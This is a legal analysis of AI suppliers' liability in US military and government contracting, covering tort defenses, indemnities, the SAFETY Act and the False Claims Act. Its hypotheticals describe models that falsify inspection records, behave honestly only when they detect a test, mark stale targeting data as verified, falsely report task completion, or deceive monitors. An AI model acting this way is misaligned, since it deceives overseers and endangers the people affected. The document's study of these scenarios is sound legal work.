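Foreign victims once had another way to sue. The Alien Tort Statute of 1789 lets federal courts hear suits by foreigners over torts that violate international law. From 1980 on, victims of torture and other abuses used it to sue officials and, later, companies. In 2004 the Supreme Court allowed for a narrow set of such claims, but it never approved one.

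On June 23, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe*, by six votes to three, that judges may no longer create new claims for violations of international norms. The plaintiffs were followers of Falun Gong, a religious movement that the Chinese government persecutes. They alleged that Cisco had built surveillance technology that helped the authorities find and torture them. Justice Amy Coney Barrett reasoned that creating claims is Congress's job, and that these suits always risk interfering with foreign policy. She preserved claims for only three wrongs known to eighteenth-century lawyers: piracy, violating a promise of safe passage, and infringing the rights of ambassadors.

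Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, accused the majority of overruling the 2004 decision without admitting it. Eight justices agreed that a separate law, the Torture Victim Protection Act, does not cover companies or people who merely help a torturer. The ruling also helps AI developers, since a developer whose model identified dissidents for a foreign government would face much the same claim.

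Because of *Cisco*, an appeals court soon struck down the only trial verdict won by victims of US torture after September 11. Three Iraqis (a school principal, a fruit vendor and a journalist) had sued the contractor CACI in 2008 over their treatment at Abu Ghraib, where it provided interrogators. The case survived more than twenty motions to dismiss, according to the Center for Constitutional Rights' *Following Radical Supreme Court Ruling, Appeals Court Strikes Down Historic Verdict* (2026). The first jury could not agree. In November 2024 a second jury found CACI liable for conspiring in torture and in cruel, inhuman and degrading treatment, and awarded each man $14 million, or $42 million in all.

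The Fourth Circuit upheld the verdict in March 2026 by two votes to one. After *Cisco*, the men argued that their claims still qualified because they resembled piracy. They said CACI had committed cruelties for profit, without a government's authority, in a place beyond any foreign government's control. The Fourth Circuit rejected the argument on August 28 in *Al Shimari v. CACI Premier Technology* (2026) and ordered the case dismissed. Judge Marvin Quattlebaum added that piracy means robbery at sea. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I* (2026) called the result "not surprising, though it is saddening".

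The Abu Ghraib plaintiffs originally brought state-law claims as well, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fourth Circuit Affirms $42 Million Jury Verdict in Abu Ghraib Case*. But by the time *Hencely* improved the prospects of such claims, only their two claims under the Alien Tort Statute remained. Other foreign victims can still bring ordinary tort claims against US companies, though they may have to do so under their own country's law.

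### The helicopter crash in a war zone

*Hencely* changes the overseas version of the helicopter case. Before April 2026, the developer could have asked some courts to dismiss the claim by the local civilian's family on the ground that the maintenance agent was working for a combat unit under military command. Now it would have to show that the military ordered or authorized the disputed conduct. Nobody ordered the false inspection record, just as the Army never told Fluor to leave Nayeb unsupervised.

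*Koohi* would not bar the civilian's claim, because the military directed no force at the civilian or at the village where the helicopter fell.

The crew member's family is in much the same position as Hencely, who could sue a contractor even though he was a soldier injured on duty. Both would still face a difficult trial. The developer would blame the commander who pressed for more flights and the mechanic who never looked at the part. Neither would be a defendant, and in some states the developer could have to pay for their share of the fault.

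The suit would probably fail if the commander had decided that aircraft would fly past their inspection dates during the campaign. The false entry might then have made no difference to the crash, and the families would be challenging a military decision about acceptable risk.

### A targeting recommendation

A supplier faces much less risk of liability when its model recommends a target. Suppose a model labels a building as a weapons store, an officer approves the strike, and the building turns out to be a clinic. The officer directed force at it in an authorized operation, so *Koohi* applies almost exactly. The approval also makes the strike the military's own decision, as *Hencely* requires. *Koohi* binds federal judges in California, where several large developers are based, so a court there would probably dismiss the claim.

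The victims' best reply would be to separate the strike from the defect in the recommendation. The military might have required the model to flag any target whose data were more than a year old. If the model instead marked old data as verified so that it could finish its list, the supplier's product violated an explicit instruction, and the officer's decision, though real, was based on a false record.

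No court has decided such a case. *Hencely* gives the victims a serious argument, though they would have to overcome the idea that nobody owes a target reasonable care. The outcome of a trial would also depend on why the officer trusted the model, which is the kind of inquiry that worried Alito. The victims would have a better chance if the system had fired without an officer's approval, or had struck a different building from the one the officer chose.

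### The school in Minab

Victims cannot bring these claims unless they know a model was involved. On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. Counts of the dead vary, but The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) put the number at 175 or more, most of them children, and reported that a preliminary US military investigation had found the United States responsible. The Washington Post (2026) reported that the cause was probably an intelligence error.

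Suspicion quickly fell on AI. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior US officials, the Pentagon used the Maven system to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. This shows that AI played a part in the campaign, but not that it selected the school as a target. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign who blamed human error.

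In July, The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relayed a similar account from CNN. Three sources told CNN that officials ignored repeated warnings to recheck outdated intelligence, even though the Pentagon's target-development platform contained the alerts. If this is right, the software's supplier might have a good defense. But all three sources are anonymous, and the official findings that could confirm their account were still secret more than 120 days after the strike (AP, 2026).

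On November 22, Iranian state television reported in *Iran says lawsuits filed in US, four European countries over US attack* (PressTV, 2026) that the government had submitted evidence to courts in those countries. There is no independent confirmation of a US suit, and no known suit names an AI company. On November 30, *‘They never came home’* (PressTV, 2026) described a first civil hearing in Tehran, where bereaved families testified. A US court would almost certainly dismiss a tort claim against the United States, because the deaths occurred abroad and in combat.

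A claim against a supplier could fail even earlier. Federal courts dismiss a complaint unless it alleges enough facts to make the claim plausible, and claimants usually get the other side's records only after passing that test. A family in Minab would need to explain how a particular model contributed to the strike before it could ask for the logs that might show whether one did.

The developer may not know whether its model contributed to a mistaken strike either. If the model runs on a classified network, the military controls the records of how officers used it, and the developer's engineers may lack the clearance or permission to see them. A developer that operates its own safeguards on the network, as OpenAI says it does, may learn more, but those safeguards might reveal only that someone asked about a set of coordinates, not whether an officer relied on the answer. If the model did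 contribute, the developer could keep supplying it to other customers without knowing that anything needed fixing.

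## Indemnities, damage caps and insurance

A supplier whose defenses fail may still avoid paying the judgment. The government can promise in advance to cover the cost (an indemnity). Congress has also capped damages or barred claims for certain products and orders. A company that has not arranged protection before an accident usually cannot recover anything from the government, even if the government was mostly to blame.

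### Paying alone

Stencel Aero Engineering made the emergency escape system for an F-100 fighter. The system malfunctioned in midair in 1973 and permanently injured Captain John Donham of the Missouri Air National Guard, who sued both Stencel and the government. Stencel blamed the government's specifications and components and asked the government to repay anything the company owed Donham. The Supreme Court rejected this claim in 1977 under the *Feres* rule.

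Hercules, one of the makers of Agent Orange, used contract law to seek reimbursement from the government for the roughly $18.8 million it had paid toward the 1984 settlement with veterans. It argued that the government owed it the money for having set the formula and compelled production. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court ruled against the company by six votes to two. When the government supplies specifications, it implicitly promises that they are adequate for making the product, but the Court declined to extend that promise to lawsuits by third parties.

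The Court also declined to infer a promise of indemnity, largely because the Anti-Deficiency Act bars officials from committing money that Congress has not appropriated. Nobody can know in advance what an open-ended promise to cover injury claims will cost, so an official who makes one breaks the law unless another statute allows it.

The same rule applies when AI companies sell to the government on ordinary business terms, which often require customers to indemnify the company for claims arising from their use of the model. A standard federal contract clause makes such a term unenforceable against the government if it would violate the Anti-Deficiency Act.

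### Indemnity for unusually hazardous risks

The main exception is Public Law 85-804, a 1958 statute that lets the President authorize agencies to make defense contracts without following many of the usual contracting laws. The government's main purchasing rulebook, the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), sets out the details in *Extraordinary Contractual Actions* (2026). It allows only the head of an agency, such as the Secretary of the Army, to indemnify a contractor against "unusually hazardous or nuclear risks", and these indemnities can exceed the money Congress has appropriated. Schwabe's *FAR Part 50* (2025) shows that the government kept the indemnity power when it rewrote this part of the rulebook in 2025.

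A contractor seeking an indemnity has to define the risk, explain how the contract exposes it to that risk, and list all its relevant insurance. The contracting officer then has to tell the agency head that an indemnity would help national defense, that the contractor is following the government's safety requirements, and that its liability could exceed the financial protection reasonably available. The contractor does not have to show that its product is safe, and an AI developer has to meet safety requirements for its model's honesty only if the government has set them.

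The indemnity covers third parties' injury and property claims, and some damage to the contractor's own property, to the extent that insurance does not pay. It excludes losses caused by willful misconduct or bad faith by the company's "principal officials", according to SamSearch's *FAR 52.250-1 Indemnification Under Public Law 85-804* (2026). An engineer's carelessness would therefore not normally void it. As a partial safeguard, the rulebook forbids any use of the statute "in a manner that encourages carelessness and laxity".

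An indemnity does not take away the victims' claim. If the crew member's family in the helicopter case won against an indemnified developer, they would collect their damages and the Treasury would pay. They would be much better off than if the developer had won under *Boyle*.

The Pentagon approves most of the requests it decides. LaPlante (2022), a report to Congress from the department's acquisition chief, counted 76 requests between October 2018 and April 2022 under this statute and a narrower one for research. Officials had decided 63 and approved 59. Most requests involved rockets, missiles or explosive propellants, none was based on the secrecy of a program, and the Army had received no requests.

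The law does not exclude AI from indemnity for unusually hazardous risks. Neither the research statute nor the executive order implementing Public Law 85-804 defines such a risk, so the contract has to. But the Navy rejected indemnity requests for Tomahawk and hypersonic missiles because it thought their non-nuclear risks were not unusual enough, and it believed the Tomahawk's suppliers could buy adequate insurance. If those missiles do not qualify, AI that schedules maintenance probably won't either. A model that helps control weapons would have a better chance.

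The best precedent for AI suppliers may be the indemnities given to commercial airlines that fly military missions. U.S. Transportation Command approved nearly 30 of these indemnities because the government's war-risk insurance left gaps in the airlines' coverage, and LaPlante called them a necessary safety net. An AI developer could make the same argument if insurers refused to cover its military work, especially work on a classified network whose uses it could not describe to them.

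### Hazardous military research

The research statute, 10 U.S.C. 3861, lets the secretary of a military department approve an indemnity in a research or development contract. Under a defense purchasing rule, *Indemnification under research and development contracts*, the indemnity can cover deaths, injuries and property damage that result from a risk the contract defines as unusually hazardous. It covers only losses that arise directly from performing the contract and that insurance or another source has not paid for.

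This fits a live experiment better than a product in daily use. If a developer were testing an AI pilot for the Air Force and the aircraft hit a house, the harm would arise directly from the research. Once the Air Force had bought the finished system and put it into service, a crash would be much harder to connect to the research contract. The 2025 awards to frontier developers present a further problem because CDAO, the office that made them, is not part of any military department.

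### How the SAFETY Act review works

Congress passed the SAFETY Act in 2002 because it feared that companies would not sell security technology if lawsuits over a single terrorist attack could ruin them. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) reviews each technology before granting it one of two main levels of protection.

The lower level is called designation. The criteria in the United States Code's *Support Anti-Terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies* (2023) include evidence that the technology works, the size of the seller's possible liability, how likely the technology is to stay off the market without protection, and the danger to the public if it does. A technology need not meet every criterion. Under the Department of Homeland Security's *Regulations Implementing the Support Anti-terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies Act of 2002* (2006), officials may examine laboratory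 tests, field results and classified studies, consult outside experts, or run their own studies. They have 90 days to decide on a complete application and can take another 45 without giving a reason, and the applicant cannot appeal their decision.

Officials also set how much liability insurance the seller must carry, and that amount caps what the seller can owe for all claims from one attack. The cap stays the same even if the seller lets the policy lapse. Victims cannot recover punitive damages, and payments they receive from other sources reduce their award. According to DHS, they can sue only the seller, not its suppliers or customers. A developer whose model was one component of an integrator's approved system might therefore be protected without applying for approval itself.

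Certification, the higher level, requires a closer safety review. The seller must analyze the technology's hazards and give DHS all the results. Officials then conduct a "comprehensive review" of the design to decide whether the technology will perform as intended, matches the seller's specifications, and is safe for its intended use. If it passes, courts must presume that the government contractor defense applies, even when the customer was a private company and no government agency had written specifications.

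Victims can overcome that presumption only with evidence of fraud or willful misconduct in the application. DHS's 2006 rule made this harder by requiring "clear and convincing evidence" of a deliberate attempt to deceive the department. If a seller honestly reported everything it knew and discovered a year later that its model had hidden failed scans, the discovery would not defeat the defense for systems it had already sold.

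DHS also maintains that Congress adopted the *Boyle* defense as it stood in 2002, so later decisions cannot narrow it. If DHS is right, *Hencely* would not weaken a certification, but no court has had to decide the question.

The rules on product changes would matter a great deal for AI. An earlier version ended protection automatically if the seller made a significant modification without approval. DHS dropped the provision after companies complained that a court might treat a routine change as significant. Sellers may now make routine changes freely but must report any change that takes the product outside its approved description. If DHS does not respond within 60 days, the changed product is approved.

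A broad description, such as "software that identifies weapons in video", could cover a new model with different faults. But Inside Government Contracts' *OSAI issues guidance on the government contractor defense for certified anti-terror technologies* (2015) reports that DHS makes the defense depend on a valid certification and no unapproved material changes. A developer that replaced its model every few months would have to decide each time whether the change was material.

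### Terrorism and ordinary accidents

The statute applies only to claims arising from an act of terrorism. The act must be unlawful, cause harm in the United States (with an exception for some US ships and aircraft), and involve means intended to cause mass destruction, injury or other loss. The Secretary of Homeland Security decides whether an event qualifies. The helicopter crash would not qualify because it was not an attack. For the same reason, neither would most accidents caused by misalignment.

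In 2018, MGM Resorts sued victims of a gunman who had killed 60 people at a Las Vegas concert the year before. It asked courts to declare that the SAFETY Act protected it because its security contractor had approval under the Act. In 2019, before any court had ruled on the argument, the company agreed to a settlement of up to $800 million.

A frontier model could still qualify for some work, because the statute covers information technology modified or bought specifically to prevent or detect terrorism. A general-purpose model adapted to search cargo records for bomb parts might be eligible, for example. The required hazard analysis could include tests of whether the model conceals its mistakes, although neither the statute nor the rule specifically requires such tests.

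### Complying with government orders

The Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute, lets the President require companies to fill national defense orders before other customers' orders. Under govinfo's *Liability for compliance with invalid regulations*, nobody is liable for damages "resulting directly or indirectly from compliance" with an order under the Act, even if the order later proves invalid. Companies receive this protection without applying for it or submitting safety evidence.

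The Act's protection applies most clearly to contract disputes. During the Vietnam War, McDonnell Douglas delivered airliners late because military needs took priority, and the Fifth Circuit held in 1976 that the Act could excuse the delays. Its application to injury claims is less clear. If the government ordered a developer to supply its model within a week, the company could argue that it had no time for further tests and that the injury resulted indirectly from obeying the order. But the order would not have required the model to falsify inspections, and a court might hold the developer responsible for a fault that existed before the order.

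*Hercules* also limits the value of this protection. The company argued that the Act entitled it to repayment because the government had compelled it to make Agent Orange. The Supreme Court held that the provision gives immunity but not indemnity, so a company that settles instead of relying on the immunity cannot use it to recover the settlement from the government.

The government has already used the Act to gather information about AI. *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) describes the Biden administration's plan to make developers report their safety tests. *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) covers the Pentagon's 2026 ultimatum to Anthropic, in which the Act came up again. According to *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (Phillips, 2026),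 the Act's emergency powers were still untested on frontier models in September, and the Act was due to expire in December.

### The nuclear comparison

Nuclear power has a more complete system. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the operator of a large reactor must carry $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country contributes up to about $166 million per reactor. Together these layers provide roughly $16 billion, which is also the limit on liability. Congress has promised to consider further compensation if that runs out. In 2024 it extended the Act to 2065.

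In return for the cap, operators have to give up certain defenses after a sufficiently serious accident, so victims do not have to prove negligence. The Energy Department separately indemnifies its own nuclear contractors. A SAFETY Act certification is much worse for victims, since it can defeat their claims without providing another source of money.

The AI industry has no such pool. Building one would be harder than it was for reactors, because there are only a few frontier developers to share the cost and an accident may leave no clear evidence of whose model caused it. But Price-Anderson shows that Congress can limit a company's liability and still make sure victims are paid.

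### Contract limits and insurance exclusions

Suppliers also protect themselves with limitation-of-liability clauses, which restrict what a customer can recover. Commercial software terms often cap damages at the fees paid over the previous year. Standard federal clauses commonly relieve a supplier of liability when a defect damages government property after the government has accepted the work. The supplier remains liable if its managers acted in bad faith, and for losses covered by insurance. Prototype deals are often other transaction agreements, which are exempt from most procurement rules, so the two sides can negotiate their own limits.

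If the maintenance contract contained such a clause, the Army might have to bear the cost of the helicopter. The families never signed the contract, so the clause would not reduce what they could recover from the developer.

The remaining protection is insurance, but some insurers are cutting back their coverage of AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy language for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. One removes bodily injury and property damage from a company's general liability coverage. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader "absolute" exclusion, which applies to almost any claim connected with AI under certain professional and management policies. Standard general liability policies already exclude war. A developer can try to buy special coverage or set aside its own money, but it should not assume that an ordinary policy would pay for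 the helicopter crash.

These exclusions could help suppliers get government protection. They would support a request under Public Law 85-804, because approval depends partly on what insurance is available. They could also lower a supplier's liability cap under the SAFETY Act, because DHS cannot require more insurance than the world market reasonably offers. If insurers would cover a type of AI only up to $10 million, its seller might owe victims of a terrorist attack no more than that.

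### AI companies with protection

Several makers of narrow AI tools have SAFETY Act protection. ZeroEyes, whose software looks for guns in video, moved from a limited approval to full designation by showing a record of testing and successful use, according to Security Systems News' *ZeroEyes achieves full SAFETY Act Designation*. The Department of Homeland Security's *Developmental Testing & Evaluation (DT&E) Designations* lists two similar products with trial approval, VOLT AI from July 2025 and ROC Watch from July 2026. Trial approval normally lasts up to three years, and officials can end it at any time. Because it lets a company collect evidence from real use, it would suit a new AI system better than a long approval based on early tests.

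Approval does not confirm everything a company says about its product. The Department of Homeland Security's *Approved Technologies* lists Evolv Express, a weapons scanner, as a "walk-through metal detector" approved in September 2026. Two years earlier, the Federal Trade Commission had accused its maker of exaggerating what its AI-powered scanners could detect.

No frontier developer is publicly known to have sought or received SAFETY Act approval or a government indemnity for its models. This is only weak evidence that none has asked, because DHS keeps even the existence of a SAFETY Act application confidential, and the Pentagon can classify the parts of an indemnity decision that describe the risk. The New American's *OpenAI Backs Bill Shielding AI Firms From Liability in Mass-harm Scenarios* reports that OpenAI has supported a proposed state law to limit developers' liability for mass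 harm.

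## What a supplier owes the government for a defective or misdescribed model

A supplier that defeats every claim by injured people can still owe money to the agency that bought its model. *Boyle* protects the government's choice of a design, so it does not help a supplier when the government complains that it did not get what it chose. *Yearsley* covers what the government authorized, and agencies do not authorize companies to mislead them. For example, 3M's settlement with the government over its earplugs resolved a fraud claim.

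The government can rely on contract law when a model falls short of what the supplier promised, even if the supplier was honest. If the supplier was dishonest, the False Claims Act allows much larger awards.

### Accepting and rejecting a model

Under a standard federal supply contract, the government may inspect goods before accepting them and reject any that do not meet the contract's requirements. Acceptance is normally final. The main exceptions are fraud, gross mistakes amounting to fraud, and latent defects, which are flaws present at acceptance that a reasonable inspection would have missed.

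Misalignment could be a good example of a latent defect. If the maintenance agent kept honest records only when it detected a test, the Army could have tested it carefully and still accepted it. But the Army would have to show that the version it accepted already had the flaw, and the developer may have updated the model several times since. The Army would also need a contract term that the agent failed to meet. If the contract required only that a named model be available 99.9% of the time, the developer could comply while supplying a model that faked inspections.

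A warranty can fill this gap because it is a promise about quality that lasts beyond acceptance. McCarter & English's *Flag On The Field* advises contractors to expect negotiated service terms on an AI system's error rates, functions and limitations. A maximum rate of false records, for example, would give the agency a specific term to enforce.

When a supplier fails to perform, the government can terminate the contract for default, buy a replacement elsewhere and charge the supplier the extra cost. It can also terminate for its own convenience when nobody is at fault, but then it has to pay for the work already done.

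### Commercial products and prototypes

These remedies are weaker for commercial products, which include most frontier models. Under the standard commercial clause, the supplier warrants that the product is fit for the particular purpose described in the contract, but a contract for a general-purpose model may describe hardly any purpose.

The government can demand repair, replacement or a price reduction, but it has to act within a reasonable time and before the item changes substantially. The second condition suits physical goods such as trucks better than a model that its developer keeps updating. Unless an express warranty provides otherwise, the supplier does not owe consequential damages, meaning further losses that the defect causes.

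An other transaction agreement does not have to include any of these clauses, so the agency's rights depend on what its negotiators thought to ask for. Under the Pentagon's 2025 awards to frontier developers, the simplest remedy may be to stop ordering services.

### The elements of a false claim

The False Claims Act applies to companies that knowingly submit false claims for federal money, or knowingly use false records that are material to such claims. The government or a whistleblower must prove four things.

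The first is falsity. A claim is factually false if the company bills for something it never delivered. It is legally false if the company wrongly certifies, openly or by implication, that it has met a legal or contractual requirement. The leading case on implied certification is *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016). A Massachusetts mental health clinic had billed Medicaid using codes for particular kinds of counseling, although many of its staff lacked the required licenses or qualifications. The Supreme Court held that a bill can be fraudulent if it makes specific representations about a service and omits a violation that makes them misleading half-truths.

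Under the False Claims Act, knowledge includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, and does not require specific intent to defraud. In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023), whistleblowers accused pharmacies of reporting inflated prices to government health programs. The Supreme Court unanimously held that knowledge depends on what the defendant believed when it submitted the claims. A company cannot escape liability with a reasonable interpretation of the rules that its lawyers thought of later.

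The falsehood must also be material, meaning it would matter to the government's decision to pay. *Escobar* called this standard "demanding". Minor violations do not meet it, and calling a term a condition of payment does not by itself make a violation of that term material. Courts look at what the government does, or would probably do, when it learns of such violations.

Finally, the falsehood must be connected to a request for payment. A misleading web page is not a false claim by itself. But if a company wins a contract by fraud, even its accurate invoices can be false claims. Federal trial judge Michael Truncale (2023) called this theory fraudulent inducement in *United States of America ex rel. Brooks Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group*, a ruling about a vaccine's clinical trial.

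### Triple damages and whistleblowers

A company that loses owes three times the government's loss, plus penalties. Settlements usually cost less. The Department of Justice's *Honeywell Settlement Agreement* (2026), which resolved cybersecurity allegations, set the payment at about $2.04 million, or 2.1 times the $972,628 it counted as restitution.

Private whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf under the Act's qui tam provisions. The complaint stays secret while the government investigates and decides whether to take over the case. If it declines, they can continue alone. A successful whistleblower typically receives 15% to 30% of the recovery.

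False Claims Act settlements and judgments exceeded $6.8 billion in fiscal year 2025, the highest total ever for a single year, according to the Department of Justice's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. More than $5.7 billion of that involved health care. Whistleblowers filed a record 1,297 suits, about three-quarters of all new matters according to Crowell & Moring's *The Top FCA Developments Of 2025*.

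Those suits face a constitutional challenge. In 2024 a federal judge in Florida held that whistleblowers exercise the power of federal officers without a proper appointment. The Eleventh Circuit reversed on September 1, 2026, because a whistleblower's role lasts only as long as the case. The court left two other arguments, about the President's control of law enforcement, for the trial judge to consider (Cleary Gottlieb, *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA's Qui Tam Provisions*, 2026). Every appeals court to decide the question has upheld these suits, but three Supreme Court justices have expressed interest in hearing a challenge.

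Another challenge is pending in Janssen's Third Circuit appeal of a $1.64 billion award. The court has appointed a mediator, so the parties might settle before it rules, according to Morrison Foerster's *True Facts About False Claims* (2026). If the challengers eventually win, the Justice Department could still sue under the Act, but it would have to find and pursue many more cases itself.

### Cybersecurity settlements

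The closest precedents for a misdescribed AI model are cybersecurity settlements. Crowell & Moring counted nine in 2025, worth more than $50 million in total, over three times the previous year's amount.

In the case most like a dispute over a model's design, Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, paid $9.8 million to settle. The government alleged that the company sold agencies machines with vulnerable software, lacked an adequate program for finding and fixing the flaws, and falsely claimed to meet security standards. A former Illumina director brought the suit and received $1.9 million, according to the Department of Justice's *Illumina Inc. to Pay $9.8M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*.

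MORSECORP, a defense contractor, reported a security score for itself to a government database. Outside consultants later told the company that its real score was much lower, but it allegedly did not correct the record promptly, and it paid $4.6 million. Georgia Tech's research arm paid $875,000 after the government alleged that it had reported a score for a "fictitious" or "virtual" environment instead of the systems that held the sensitive data. A developer might have a similar problem if it reported how a model behaved in an artificial test while knowing that the model behaved worse in real use.

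These settlements show what the Justice Department is willing to pursue, but they are not court rulings. Most of the cases involved written standards that the supplier had to meet, which makes falsity easier to prove. Developers and agencies have no equally settled standard for when a model passes a test for deception.

### Conflicting results on deception

Suppose a benefits agency wants a model to process appeals and asks bidders whether they have tested their models for deception. A developer replies that its model passed. Its researchers ran two tests. In ordinary conditions the model almost never misreported its work, but when they gave it a target to meet, it falsely reported finishing 18% of its tasks. The agency signs a contract and pays $10 million.

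Leaving out the second result looks like the kind of half-truth that *Escobar* describes, because the agency plans to give the model targets. The developer could argue that its answer was true, since the model did pass a test.

The case for knowledge would be strong if the sales staff had seen the second result. If they never asked the researchers, their failure to check might amount to reckless disregard. The developer would have a good defense under *SuperValu* if it honestly believed at the time that the second test was broken, but messages in which employees worried about the result would undermine that defense.

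The agency's question is good evidence of materiality, but a contract term would be better evidence. Under a December 2025 White House budget office memorandum, civilian agencies ask AI vendors for documents such as system cards and decide which disclosure requirements are material to payment, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025). The memorandum exempts national security systems, so military buyers may have to write their own terms.

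The government could argue fraudulent inducement because the statement helped win the contract. Under Truncale's version, the government must also prove that the company never intended to perform as promised. It could prove this more easily if the contract required a model that had passed under realistic conditions.

If the agency proved that the defect made the model worth only $6 million, its loss would be $4 million and the developer would owe three times that, or $12 million, plus penalties. If the model was worthless for processing appeals, the damages would be three times the full price, or $30 million. A researcher who reported the hidden result and won the smaller case could receive between $1.8 million and $3.6 million of the $12 million.

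### A developer that ran no test

If the same developer had never tested for deception and had told the agency nothing about it, the fraud case would probably fail. The Act does not require anyone to test a product. Deliberate ignorance counts as knowledge only when the company has made a false claim, and this developer made no claim about deception. The agency could still use its contract remedies if the model was unfit for the purpose described in the contract.

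The result changes if the contract requires a test. DRI Relays, which makes electrical parts for military equipment, agreed to pay $15.7 million over allegations that it billed the Pentagon for military-grade parts without running the tests that the grade required. A developer that skipped a required test for deception and billed the government anyway would be in a similar position.

Calling the model "reliably honest" without testing it would also be risky for the developer. A court might dismiss the phrase as vague sales talk, or find that the developer had made a factual claim with reckless disregard for its truth. An untested specific claim, such as a false-report rate below 1%, would be much harder to defend.

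### When the government knows and keeps paying

Under *Escobar*, if the government pays in full despite actual knowledge of a violation, that is very strong evidence that the violation was not material. The closest case for AI developers involved test data for Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine. In July 2020 the Pentagon agreed to buy 100 million doses for $1.95 billion through an other transaction agreement. Brook Jackson, who worked for 18 days at Ventavia, a company running some of the trial sites, alleged that its staff had falsified records and broken the trial's rules.

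Truncale dismissed Jackson's suit in 2023. The ordinary procurement rules did not apply, and the agreement made payment depend on authorization by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), not on how Pfizer ran the trial. The FDA had known of Jackson's allegations since September 2020 and authorized the vaccine anyway. Jackson argued that the government might have had no other supplier, but Truncale found this implausible because other companies were developing vaccines.

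The judge later let Jackson add a claim of fraudulent inducement, but the government intervened and asked for dismissal. The Fifth Circuit affirmed that dismissal on November 13. Judge Don Willett explained for the court in *United States of America, ex rel, Brook Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group* (2026) that whistleblowers can bring these suits but the claims still belong to the government. An agency that depended on an AI model could likewise ask the Justice Department to end a suit against the model's developer.

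The case also shows how much the payment terms matter. If an AI contract makes payment depend only on approval by a Pentagon testing office, a court may ask what that office knew, even if the unit using the model knew nothing. A contract that requires accurate test results would put the government in a better position.

A developer would have a strong defense if it gave the agency the 18% figure and the agency kept paying. The same disclosure could help it meet *Boyle*'s warning condition if someone were later hurt. General news about deceptive models should help the developer much less, because the agency would not learn from it that the developer's statement was false.

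### Disclosure and debarment

Many larger contracts under the ordinary procurement rules require the supplier to report its own violations. The supplier must promptly tell the agency's inspector general in writing when it has credible evidence that it has broken the False Claims Act or certain criminal fraud laws in connection with the contract. Discovering that a model deceives people does not by itself trigger this duty. In the example, the duty would probably arise once managers realized that the second test contradicted what they had told the agency.

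Disclosure can reduce what a supplier owes. A court may lower damages from triple to double if the company reports what it knows within 30 days of learning it, cooperates fully, and comes forward before any enforcement action begins and before it knows of an investigation. The Justice Department also gives credit for disclosure in settlements. DRI's new owner told the Pentagon about the missing tests in January 2021, about three months after buying the company.

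Agencies can also suspend or debar a supplier. Either measure bars the company from new contracts across the executive branch, though agencies can make exceptions and can usually continue existing contracts. Suspension applies temporarily while an investigation or legal case continues. Debarment usually lasts up to three years, and the grounds include fraud, serious breaches of contract and a senior manager's knowing failure to report violations.

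Debarment is meant to protect the government, so a company can avoid it by showing that it has fixed the problem. Agencies may also be reluctant to debar a frontier developer because they have few comparable suppliers.

### Safety statements required by states

Investigators can compare what a developer told its customer with what it disclosed under state transparency laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, disclose their assessments of catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to Business Law Today's *Show Me Your System Cards*.

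New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and is due to take effect in January 2027. In November the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce it.

Lawyers already use developers' publications as evidence. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, a suit over a teenager's suicide, the parents cite OpenAI's system documentation to argue that the company knew of the risk, while OpenAI cites the same material to argue that it tested carefully. Business Law Today warns that gaps between public summaries and internal findings will be central to such cases.

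A published framework could even change the result for the developer that ran no test. If the framework promised deception tests before every major release, and the developer attached it to its bid or the contract incorporated it, the government could point to a specific false statement. If the agency never saw the framework, the government would find it hard to connect that statement to a payment.

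Both laws focus on catastrophic risks, so many ordinary failures will not appear in these documents. California's threshold is a single incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. But its definition of a critical incident also includes some cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls. A report of such an incident would help establish when the company knew about the deception. A company that told California in March that its model had deceived its monitors would struggle to explain why it claimed in an April bid that the model had passed its deception tests.

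## Liability of suppliers to British and European governments

Britain and European Union (EU) countries also buy military AI, partly from the same companies as the Pentagon. A 2025 partnership between the British government and Palantir could put up to £750 million into AI-enabled technology (Sari and Evans, 2026, *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*). Neither British nor EU law has a *Boyle* defense for suppliers that build what a government specified. Britain also lets more people sue the government than the United States does, so a supplier is less often the only possible defendant.

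### Suing the Crown

British law calls the government "the Crown", and until 1947 nobody could sue it in tort. An injured person sued the careless official instead, and the Crown usually paid the damages, although it had no legal duty to. The *Crown Proceedings Act, 1947* made the Crown liable for the torts of its servants and agents as if it were a private person. The Act has exceptions, but it has no general exception for discretionary decisions and none for injuries abroad. Those are the two exceptions that do most to defeat claims against the US government.

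The Crown is no more liable for independent contractors than a private person is, and a private customer is not usually liable for a contractor's negligence. A claim over how a developer trained its model would therefore be against the developer, as in the United States.

Section 10 of the 1947 Act barred service members from suing the Crown or its personnel for injuries suffered on duty or on military premises, including injuries from defective equipment, if a minister certified that the injury counted toward a service pension. This prevented most service members from suing, an effect close to that of the American *Feres* rule. The section did not protect manufacturers.

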